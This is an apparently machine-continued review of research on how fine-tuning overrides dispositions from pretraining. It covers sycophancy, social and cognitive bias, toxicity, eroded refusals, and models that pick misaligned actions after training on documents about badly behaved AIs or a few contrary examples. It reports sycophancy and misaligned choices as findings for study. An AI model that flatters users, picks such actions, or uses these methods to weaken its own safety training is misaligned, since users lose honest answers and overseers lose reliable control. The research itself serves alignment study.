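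|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 19.47 | 7.66 | 1.35 times |
| Questions needing several steps | 11.54 | 7.77 | 1.34 times |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 31.06 | 11.90 | 1.21 times |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 30.94 | 21.12 | 1.12 times |
| Coding | 27.14 | 23.43 | 1.10 times |

On maths, the fitted accuracy curve rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 62% at 7,500. It must eventually flatten, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

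Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error to separate style from skill. The training examples all broke a problem into smaller questions before giving a final answer. Models learned this format within about 100 examples, while their reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew.

The team also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's own grading prompt, it rated the LIMA version better 84.4% of the time and the maths version better 0.24%. On the questions needing several steps, however, it rated the version trained for the task better, and that version was also more accurate.

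These curves don't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the batch size (the number of examples per training step) also changed. It was 2 for the smallest sets, 8 up to 1,000 examples and 16 beyond that. Every run made three passes over its data, so a model trained on 100 examples took 150 steps, while one trained on 75 times as many took about 1,400, only about nine times as many steps. Raghavendra and colleagues chose these batch sizes because batch size made a big difference on small datasets. A different training recipe might well give different exponents.

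Later tests have mostly supported a split between style and skill. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that, with a few examples and hints about content in the prompt, base models' answers can be as similar to aligned models' answers as those are to one another. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial changes as those made only to the network's final linear layer. Such changes to a base model were enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but a gap remained on maths and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that nothing about the hypothesis justifies restricting changes to this layer, and that training it alone is an inefficient way to adapt a model.

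Their results, measured in program length, suggest that much of the dispute is about how high a score to aim for. Without any adaptation, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. A program of roughly 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. A tiny amount of information can therefore produce a good score, as LIMA would suggest, but the best possible score may need vastly more, as Raghavendra and colleagues would expect.

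The safety result is the relevant one for dispositions. It suggests that refusing is more like layout than arithmetic, in that the model already has the abilities it needs and only has to use them. But these studies test whether the new behaviour appears, which is an override only in the weakest sense, and they do not measure the strength of the old disposition.

### Pretraining against counterexamples in RoBERTa

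Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied both pretraining and counterexamples in one experiment. They used RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that researchers typically fine-tune to classify text. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and included the public RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

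Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes from examples that fitted two different rules. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". A model could score perfectly on the training data by learning either the grammatical rule or the superficial one. Each test sentence fitted only one of the rules, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The 20 tasks of this kind paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

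The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one with no preference. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences (about 10, 30 or 100) with sentences that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Pretraining text | Preference with no disambiguating examples | Share at which grammar overtook the surface rule | Number of examples |
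|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | Not fully reached at 1% | Over 100 |
| 10 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion words | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Mixed, often grammar | Already under way at 0% | Few or none |

These patterns hold for the scores overall, but individual tasks varied a lot. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and capitalised titles, the 30-billion-word model needed 10 disambiguating examples to adopt the grammatical rule, the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100, and the 1-million-word models never adopted it.

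Models pretrained on more text needed fewer disambiguating examples during fine-tuning, because those examples agreed with what pretraining had taught. The additional pretraining had made the models more inclined to use grammar, so the prior odds had moved most of the way toward the grammatical rule before fine-tuning began.

The surface preference, by contrast, was strongest in the models with the least pretraining, so it can't have come from many pretraining cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pretrained dispositions get easier to override as pretraining grows. Warstadt and colleagues didn't run the companion test, which would add examples that fit only the surface rule. Both the counting model and the character model predict that more pretraining would raise the number of examples needed in that test.

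The researchers also checked that the models could recognise each feature when the training data were unambiguous. Most could, even with little pretraining, although two of the four grammatical features took about 100 million words of pretraining. The models had generally learned to detect grammar long before they preferred to use it. Ability and disposition again differed, with the disposition taking far more pretraining data to form.

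The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. The 1-million-word models were also smaller, with 45 million parameters against 125 million for the rest, and the 30-billion-word result comes from a single model trained on a wider range of sources. Neither difference explains why the 1-billion-word models needed fewer examples than the 100-million-word ones, which were the same size and trained on the same kind of text.

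### Social bias in image models

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied how a bias learned in pretraining changed with the amount of fine-tuning data in image recognition. They pretrained one network to label people in celebrity photos as men or women, and several control networks to detect hats, fringes or chubbiness. They then fine-tuned each network to detect something else, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the gap between the false positive rates for women and men.

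With 1,024 fine-tuning photos, the gender-trained network was more biased than the controls on 4 of 11 attributes. Wang and Russakovsky tested two of those four attributes while varying the number of photos from 16 to the full set of about 130,000. The gender-trained and control networks became equally biased at around 512 photos for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags.

The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference must come from the new task. Eyebags were harder to see than earrings and more strongly associated with gender in the fine-tuning photos. A network that guessed from gender would therefore often be right, so many of the new examples reinforced the pretrained bias instead of contradicting it. The bias shrinks in response to examples that conflict with it, and even a large dataset may contain few of them.

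Models that ended up equally biased were still biased, because the fine-tuning photos had a correlation of their own. Wang and Russakovsky kept the number of photos at 1,024 and changed the proportion of women among the people with eyebags. They started with MoCo, a widely used pretrained network, and a set in which that proportion was 20%. Raising it to 30% cut the gap in false positives from 0.46 to 0.27 with no loss on their accuracy measure. At 40%, the gap was 0.05, with a small loss. Giving more weight to some of the existing photos also helped, though less. With only 128 photos, reducing the gap took a larger change in the proportion.

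These were convolutional networks classifying faces, so the thresholds of 512 and 4,096 mean little for language models. The dependence on conflicting examples is more likely to apply to language models, and it also appears in work on sycophancy.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied it in Google's PaLM models. Both pretraining and instruction tuning (SFT on a broad collection of tasks) contributed to it. Larger base models were more sycophantic, and instruction tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat users' opinions 26% more often.

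To reduce sycophancy, they generated prompts in which a fictional professor agrees or disagrees with a claim, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The professor's opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, and the training answer was always correct. They mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps, whereas the original instruction tuning had run for up to 60,000.

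The amount of synthetic data needed depended on the test. One test used obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user claimed to believe. Before fine-tuning on synthetic data, the models tended to agree with the user, although nearly all of them rejected the same sums when no user opinion was given. Most of the change came within 500 steps, and a mixture with 16% synthetic data was enough for the larger models, which ended up with close to perfect accuracy.

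Fine-tuning for 500 steps seemed to eliminate sycophancy on the sums, but it had less effect on the other test, which asked for views on politics, philosophy and language research, where there was no correct answer. Agreement with the user fell by only 4.7% to 10.0% on that test, depending on the model. It fell most when synthetic data made up most or all of the mixture. After about 1,000 steps, the models gradually became more sycophantic again.

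The content of the examples mattered as much as their number. Wei and colleagues started from 100,000 examples and removed every claim that the model got wrong when no user opinion was attached. Claims that a model can't classify can't train it to favor the truth over the user's opinion, because the training answers are effectively random to it. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums without this filter and was nearly perfect with it. The 8-billion-parameter model did badly with or without the filter and ended up agreeing with every false sum, perhaps because its correct answers during filtering had been guesses.

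More recent work has measured how the effect varies with the number of examples in the other direction. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the DPO data contained no clear examples of caving in. Much of that data paired a preferred answer from a large, fairly sycophantic model with a rejected answer from a small, much less sycophantic one.

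When the team trained on random subsets of those pairs, sycophancy rose as a power law in the number of pairs. Matching the full DPO model took at least 75,000 pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers across the whole subset reduced the sycophancy rate to 0.6%, compared with 35% with the original labels.

So many pairs may have been needed because each one contains very little evidence. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset. In the character model, each pair would then have a likelihood ratio barely above 1. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, wrote each example to contradict the habit directly.

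### What changes the dose besides quantity

The diversity of fine-tuning examples can matter more than their number. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange or 2,000 "how to" articles from wikiHow, all with good answers. The varied set gave clearly better results, though the two sources also differ in other ways. Increasing the Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses.

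In the same series, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style had a similar effect, raising the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. The instruction-following curves of Raghavendra and colleagues predict that Llama-3-8B would get the same score from fine-tuning on 100 Conifer examples as on roughly 3,800 from Dolly. Part of this difference is due to relevance, because Conifer's prompts, unlike Dolly's, contain detailed constraints similar to those in the test.

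Fine-tuning on answers from an older model can cause unwanted changes along with the intended one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user hints at a wrong answer. It uses the model's own newly generated answer to the question without the hint as the training target. According to the paper, reusing answers from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, would also teach the newer one weaker abilities and outdated standards.

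"1,000 examples" is a less precise measure of training than it seems, because a model can see each example many times. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes over the data and picked the best version from between the fifth and tenth passes. That version had therefore seen each example five to ten times, over roughly 160 to 310 steps. During training, the model got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange text, which is usually a sign of too much repetition, but its answers got better. More passes don't always help. Warstadt and colleagues found in pilot runs that longer fine-tuning didn't improve results on their tasks, and Wei and colleagues found that it eventually made results worse.

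Which parameters the training can change also matters. Wang and Russakovsky updated the whole network, and they suggest this is why they could remove biases that had persisted in an earlier study that froze some layers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common compromise for language models, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, usually under 1% of the total. In the comparison by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a selection of training examples reached middling scores with fewer bits, while LoRA weights took more bits and reached the highest scores. Because the comparison measures bits, it doesn't show whether LoRA needs more examples than full training to change the same behaviour.

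In the one-parameter learner, doubling the learning rate halves the number of examples needed. The relationship is less clear in real models. Blank and colleagues trained some models on 25,000 preference pairs with a high learning rate and a low value of $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls the strength of the update. These models were less sycophantic than models trained on the same number of pairs with Olmo 3's standard settings, but the learning rate may not be the cause because $\beta$ changed too.

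Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach news events to the chat version of Llama-3-8B, which its developers had trained to refuse questions about anything after its training data ended. The model kept refusing, and raising the learning rate to overcome this degraded its behaviour, so the team switched to the base model, which had never learned to refuse.

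## Experiments that change pretraining and keep later training the same

Most of the experiments so far started with a pretrained model and varied the later data. Researchers can also train several models whose pretraining data differ in one respect, give them identical post-training, and compare the results to see which differences post-training did not erase.

These experiments take a lot of compute, so they usually include only a few models and one post-training recipe. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU hours. Such experiments can show that a particular amount of later data wasn't enough to remove a disposition, but not how much would have been enough.

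The toy models predict that if two models start with different probabilities of a bad behaviour and are then trained on the same data, the difference will last. In the character model, each later example multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so the gap in log odds never changes. In the counting model, with 550 billion tokens of earlier data and 4 billion of later data, the gap in probability shrinks by less than 1%. Both toy models also predict that the model that starts out worse will end up worse, which two of the experiments below contradict.

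### Documents about how AIs behave

Tice and colleagues compared four main models. The first was pretrained on ordinary web text as part of an earlier project on filtering out hazardous knowledge. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove documents about AI and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly for one model, and behaving well for the other.

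Other language models wrote these documents, which ranged from research papers to film summaries. The documents were based on 2,671 of the 4,174 test questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 45% of the matched questions, and the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AIs did so on 9%. On the textbook questions the figures were 40% and 6%, so the second model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and leaving it at 40% on the textbook ones.

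The table gives the rates on the matched questions, including those for models that saw the synthetic documents only late in training. The prompts in the last two columns described the post-trained model as "an AI assistant" or "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training, "AI assistant" | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
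|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Good-AI documents after midtraining | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Bad-AI documents after midtraining | 74% | 48% | 43% |

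After identical post-training, the two models in the main comparison were at 34% and 9%. In log odds, the gap between them was about 2.1 before post-training and 1.6 afterwards under either prompt, so roughly three quarters of it remained.

However, post-training barely changed the ordinary model. The "AI assistant" column is the fairest comparison because the base models' prompts had also described them as an AI. In that column, the rate fell only from 45% to 41%. Adding "helpful, honest, and harmless" to the prompt lowered the rate more than post-training had.

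The results for the models trained on bad-AI documents are harder to explain. The model trained on them throughout pretraining started above the ordinary model but finished well below it, at 21% against 34%. Models trained on the same kind of document only near the end of pretraining finished above the ordinary model, at 42% and 43%. Timing may explain the difference, but the late models were also trained on only about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many.

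Another unexpected result was that the same model's misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of bad-AI documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain the drop. They trained each model only once, so it could be an accident of that run.

Adding the good-AI documents late was efficient, but the effect was less durable. Making them half of a final billion tokens after midtraining brought the base model's rate down to 1%. Post-training with the "AI assistant" prompt then took it back up to 14%, while the rate for the model that had seen good-AI documents throughout rose only from 9% to 12%. Even so, a developer with a finished base model could get most of the benefit from 500 million tokens of these documents. The midtraining-only model ended up worse than the one that saw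 its documents last, so later insertion is not always less durable.

### How much the 25-point gap can bear

The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, not the disposition being measured. Tice and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why post-training slightly raised the good-AI model's rate. The mismatch also means that few of the 4 billion tokens directly conflicted with that disposition. Following midtraining with examples that directly contradict it would be a much harder test.

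The ordinary model may also be a poor baseline. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Of the four models, the ordinary one had the strongest bias toward one position, before and after post-training. Some of its high score may therefore reflect confusion about the format rather than a preference for misaligned actions.

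Other models of about the same size, trained without the synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action much less often. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the rate was 8% for Olmo 2 7B and 13% for Olmo 3 7B. Olmo 3's developers had used the same post-training data but added reinforcement learning and did far more pretraining. These models differ from the experimental ones in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they show that learning from the web doesn't inevitably lead to a rate of 34%.

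The questions are also simple, and it is fairly easy to tell which option is misaligned. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So the test measures whether a model favours the option that a stronger model would recognise as bad. That is useful for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act over a long task.

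The effect on character seems to have been fairly narrow. In the base models, good-AI documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but had little effect on broader traits such as openness and extraversion. Post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, but these reduced misaligned choices far less than documents about specific dilemmas did. Many of the tokens went to plot and scenery, and the stories were less like the test than the dilemma documents were.

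The team changed its mind about whether the pretrained disposition returns during later, harmless training. An early forum summary reported that about 120 million tokens of such training returned two models, the ordinary one and one trained on bad-AI documents, to their base-model rates. The summary presented this as evidence of elasticity. A larger run with a slightly different mix did not reproduce the result, and the researchers concluded that they had read a pattern into noise.

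The larger run, which used 728 million tokens, is most informative for the model with bad-AI documents throughout. Post-training had roughly halved that model's misalignment rate, so the rate could have risen substantially back toward its pretrained level, but no such rise appeared. The test is weaker for the ordinary model because post-training had changed it so little.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Each dataset made all four models broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining gave consistent protection. The good-AI documents changed how the models behaved before this fine-tuning, but apparently did little to stop a narrow set of bad examples from changing that behavior.

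### Toxic text that makes correction easier

The strange result with bad-AI documents has a precedent. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models at each level and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

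The base models became more toxic as the share of forum text rose. After later training, the models with more forum text were less toxic. The table compares the models with no forum text and those with 10%.

| Stage | Toxigen prompts, 0% | Toxigen prompts, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
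| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

SFT nearly eliminated the initial difference between the two models. With DPO, the same preference data lowered the Toxigen score by 22 points for the model pretrained on toxic text and by less than 3 for the clean model. Increasing the share of forum text eventually stopped helping, but at 20% the Toxigen score after DPO was 29.3, still well below the clean model's.

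Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity learns to represent it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. Some evidence from inside the networks supports this. Simple classifiers that read the activity of individual attention heads detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained with 25% forum text, though only by about one percentage point on average. Shifting the activity of the most informative heads while the model wrote also reduced toxicity much more after toxic pretraining.

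If this explanation is right, pretraining affects both the model's starting behaviour and how much each later example changes it. The toy models leave out the second effect, so they can't produce a reversal. Tice and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened with their bad-AI documents. That would fit the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining, but not the models that saw them only late, unless a distinct representation takes more than 500 million tokens to form.

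The character model could also explain a reversal if it had more than two characters. Documents about badly behaved AIs might mostly teach a model to play an obvious villain, which a modest amount of post-training could rule out. Nobody has tested this explanation against the one about representations.

### Cognitive biases that follow the base model

The effects of pretraining and fine-tuning can also be separated without pretraining a model from scratch. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two existing models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on the instruction data of both. Each dataset had about 350,000 examples, and they used three random seeds per combination of model and dataset. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer toward it.

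The fine-tuned models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. On a standard clustering measure, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by base model scored 0.10, sorting them by instruction data scored 0.03, and sorting them randomly scored 0.01. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

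The paper concludes that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. The comparison supports this, but a score of 0.10 is low. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, so most of the variation was within each group. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the comparison counts those differences as part of pretraining.

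The base models mostly did not show these biases. One test measured belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale where 1 is the strongest bias in the human direction. OLMo scored 0.04 before its original fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most models fine-tuned on the other model's data kept the sign associated with their own base. Itzhak and colleagues therefore describe pretraining as leaving a latent bias that instruction tuning brings out. In the AI-document experiment, by contrast, the disposition was already plain before post-training.

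### When the data arrive

An older experiment, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), compared learning a preference from the start with learning it later. The researchers trained very small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, a classifier scored each sentence of the training text, and the researchers put a tag before the sentence marking it as good or bad. After training, they had the model write after the "good" tag, so it could learn from bad text without imitating it. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining.

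They then took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used the tags for the rest. Neither model matched the one trained with tags throughout. On a test of leaking personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth. Even the last tenth is a much larger share of training than fine-tuning usually gets.

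This was good early evidence that learning a habit and then unlearning it is inefficient. But the later training differed between the models, and those with earlier tags also saw more tagged text. Scores were still improving when training stopped. So we can't tell whether the models that got tags later were held back by what they had already learned or just needed more tagged data.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that a filter had rated safe. For three models, they added harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They trained a fourth only on the safe text. All four then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and the same single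 pass over grade-school maths problems.

The models still differed after both stages. With ordinary sampling, the model that received safety data from the 20% mark resisted harmful requests the most after the maths training. Before any post-training, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe, which agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

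The best starting point depended on how the models generated their answers. Some models had also learned to produce a special marker near harmful text, so the researchers could discard any partial answer likely to continue with that marker. Starting at 0% was best with this method. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also meant more safety data, but they point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer. Quantity therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

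In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on the same amount of additional text, 500 million tokens, but from a different source. One copy trained on web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs, with three seeds.

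After SFT, the six copies were within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one. DPO for general helpfulness then cut refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors gave a similar result. Both copies learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in one and 6.1 in the other.

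SFT had taught both copies to refuse, so the remaining effect of pretraining was on how easily they stopped refusing. The theory of driving and rebound forces allows for this effect, but comparing the models immediately after SFT would have missed it.

The order of the documents mattered a great deal. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusals fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Another 500 million tokens of web text was enough to remove the protection.

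The effect also shrank as the final window became a smaller part of training. When the window's 500 million tokens were 1% of the preceding training, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. At 0.1% it preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and at 0.0125% about half a point. For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, which is well within the size of Olmo 3's midtraining but no longer a small addition.

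The safety-text copy retained a general readiness to refuse, so "protection" may overstate the result. It also refused more harmless requests than the other copy did, and a separate classifier's scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

### Which dispositions survived

The tendency to choose as a well-behaved AI would in a high-stakes dilemma persisted most clearly through later training. The direction of some cognitive biases also persisted when the instruction data changed, though less strongly. Differences in dark personality traits mostly disappeared, and so did the extra toxicity from forum text. The extra misalignment from documents about bad AIs persisted when the documents came late but reversed when they were present throughout.

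These cases differ in more than strength. Post-training was mostly about something other than the good-AI tendency, whereas general instruction and preference data were enough to suppress toxicity. It also matters that the good-AI documents were still present at the end of pretraining in every version that Tice and colleagues tested, as was the safety data in the work of Sam and colleagues. Only Lu and colleagues tested safety text that stopped early, and most of its benefit was gone before post-training had finished. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that a disposition lasts just because a model learned it first.

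## Experiments that set midtraining against later fine-tuning

The pretraining experiments rarely tested a learned disposition against examples that contradict it, because their post-training mostly covered other things. Midtraining takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining, so researchers can vary both the documents and the fine-tuning that follows. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did this with documents about a made-up shipping trade and found that 164 contrary examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents.

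### The charter and the profit motive

In the made-up world, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter or maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. The charter rules out crews that lack the necessary skills or have already completed three voyages that week, then favours the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules to break ties. Because the charter never mentions cost, the researchers could change the prices so that the two motives led to the same choice or to different ones.

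The base models first trained on memos, audit reports, news articles and other documents about clerks with one of the two motives, mixed half and half with ordinary text. Control models trained only on the ordinary text. The amount of document text ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Every model then trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction data, and finally on 8,192 assignment examples in which both motives led to the same answer. The test used voyages for which the motives led to different answers.

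The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones where the motives disagreed and the answer followed one of the motives.

| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
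| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples left the motive open, the charter documents largely determined it. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the documents' effect shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. Adding more documents barely helped, as the rate fell from 89% to 17% with 1 billion tokens and from 84% to 15% in an earlier run with 20 million tokens and a slightly different recipe.

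The effect of the profit documents survived fine-tuning better. After the examples favouring the charter, the profit-trained GLM-4.5-Air still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38%. This contradicts Baines and colleagues' statement that 2% was enough to reverse the preference in either direction, and elsewhere they describe it as the only case of significant resistance. Fine-tuning reversed the preference in both directions in two mid-sized Gemma models, while the smallest never responded to the documents. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

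### How much text the 164 examples contained

Baines and colleagues give three sizes for the same conflicting data, which made up 2% of examples, without reconciling them: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each example was between 300 and 1,200 tokens long, and the models made two passes over the data. 80,000 tokens is about 490 per example, which is plausible for one pass, and 180,000 is plausible for two. 45,000 would mean 274 tokens per example, below the stated minimum, so it is probably a mistake or a count by some other method.

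The 190 million tokens of documents also include repeats, because training made four passes over 47.5 million tokens. The ratio of documents to conflicting examples therefore depends heavily on the unit used to measure them.

| Unit | Charter documents | Conflicting examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 47,633 | 164 | 290 to 1 |
| Tokens, one pass | 47.5 million | about 80,000 | 600 to 1 |
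| Tokens, all passes | 190 million | about 180,000 | 1,050 to 1 |
| Tokens the model learned to predict, all passes | 190 million | about 3,600 | 53,000 to 1 |
| Training steps that included them | about 1,450 | about 250 | 6 to 1 |

The gap in the fourth row is so large because fine-tuning trained the model only on its answers, which made up about 2% of each example. The last row is an estimate from the batch sizes. Midtraining packed many documents into each step, whereas the conflicting examples were spread over about half of the 512 fine-tuning steps. The imbalance between the two kinds of data is therefore much smaller when measured in model updates than in tokens. The peak learning rate was also ten times higher in fine-tuning, although that stage trained only a small set of added parameters.

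### Why 2% was enough

In the other 8,028 examples, both motives gave the same answer, so only the 164 provided evidence about which motive to adopt, and they all favoured profit. A model that always chose the cheapest crew would get every training example right, while one that always followed the charter would get 2% of them wrong. In the character model, examples where both motives give the same answer have a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding thousands more would not offset the evidence for profit.

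Warstadt and colleagues had built their RoBERTa tasks in the same way, and there too a few dozen sentences among 10,000 often determined which rule a model learned. But those sentences supported the rule that further pretraining had made models more inclined to learn, whereas Baines and colleagues used examples that contradicted the earlier training.

These results are evidence against the counting model. The runs with 20 million and 1 billion tokens of charter documents produced similar behaviour on silent examples. The counting model predicts that the larger set would then be far harder to overturn, but it was not.

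The character model does better on that point but gets the size of the shift wrong. If the silent-example runs give the starting odds and the control model shows how much evidence the 164 examples carry, the charter-trained model should have followed the charter in about half of the cases where it picked one of the two crews. It did so in only 14%. Gradient descent may explain the difference, because it takes larger steps when an example contradicts a confident prediction. However, the same calculation predicts that the profit-trained model would stick with profit 59% of the time, and it did so 55% of the time.

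In another mixture, 80% of the examples were silent, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Most of the effect of midtraining disappeared for both motives. This is hard to explain as a weighing of evidence, because the opposing examples should have cancelled out and left the midtraining documents to determine the outcome. Contradictory examples seem to weaken an earlier disposition even when they don't favour the alternative overall.

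### What the conflicting examples left in place

In conversation, the charter-trained model that had been trained on the conflicting examples was almost indistinguishable from the one that had not. Both answered quiz questions about the charter's rules correctly and listed the rules when asked how they would pick a crew. Both also applied the rules to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two nurses, and gave answers that favoured following rules over maximising profit. They differed sharply only when they had to assign crews.

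So the override was narrow. The fine-tuning answers named a crew without explaining the choice, and the test used the same kind of task. The result doesn't show that 164 examples turned a rule-following character into a greedy one. But a developer who checked the model by asking about its values would have missed the change.

The model retained its knowledge of the charter but had stopped acting on it. Baines and colleagues added reminders to the test prompts for a charter-trained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Telling the model to follow the charter, by name, made no significant difference; only supplying the full rules did. In GLM-4.5-Air, what remained of the charter motive weakened as the researchers made the charter's preferred crew more expensive, whereas the model trained only on silent examples held steady.

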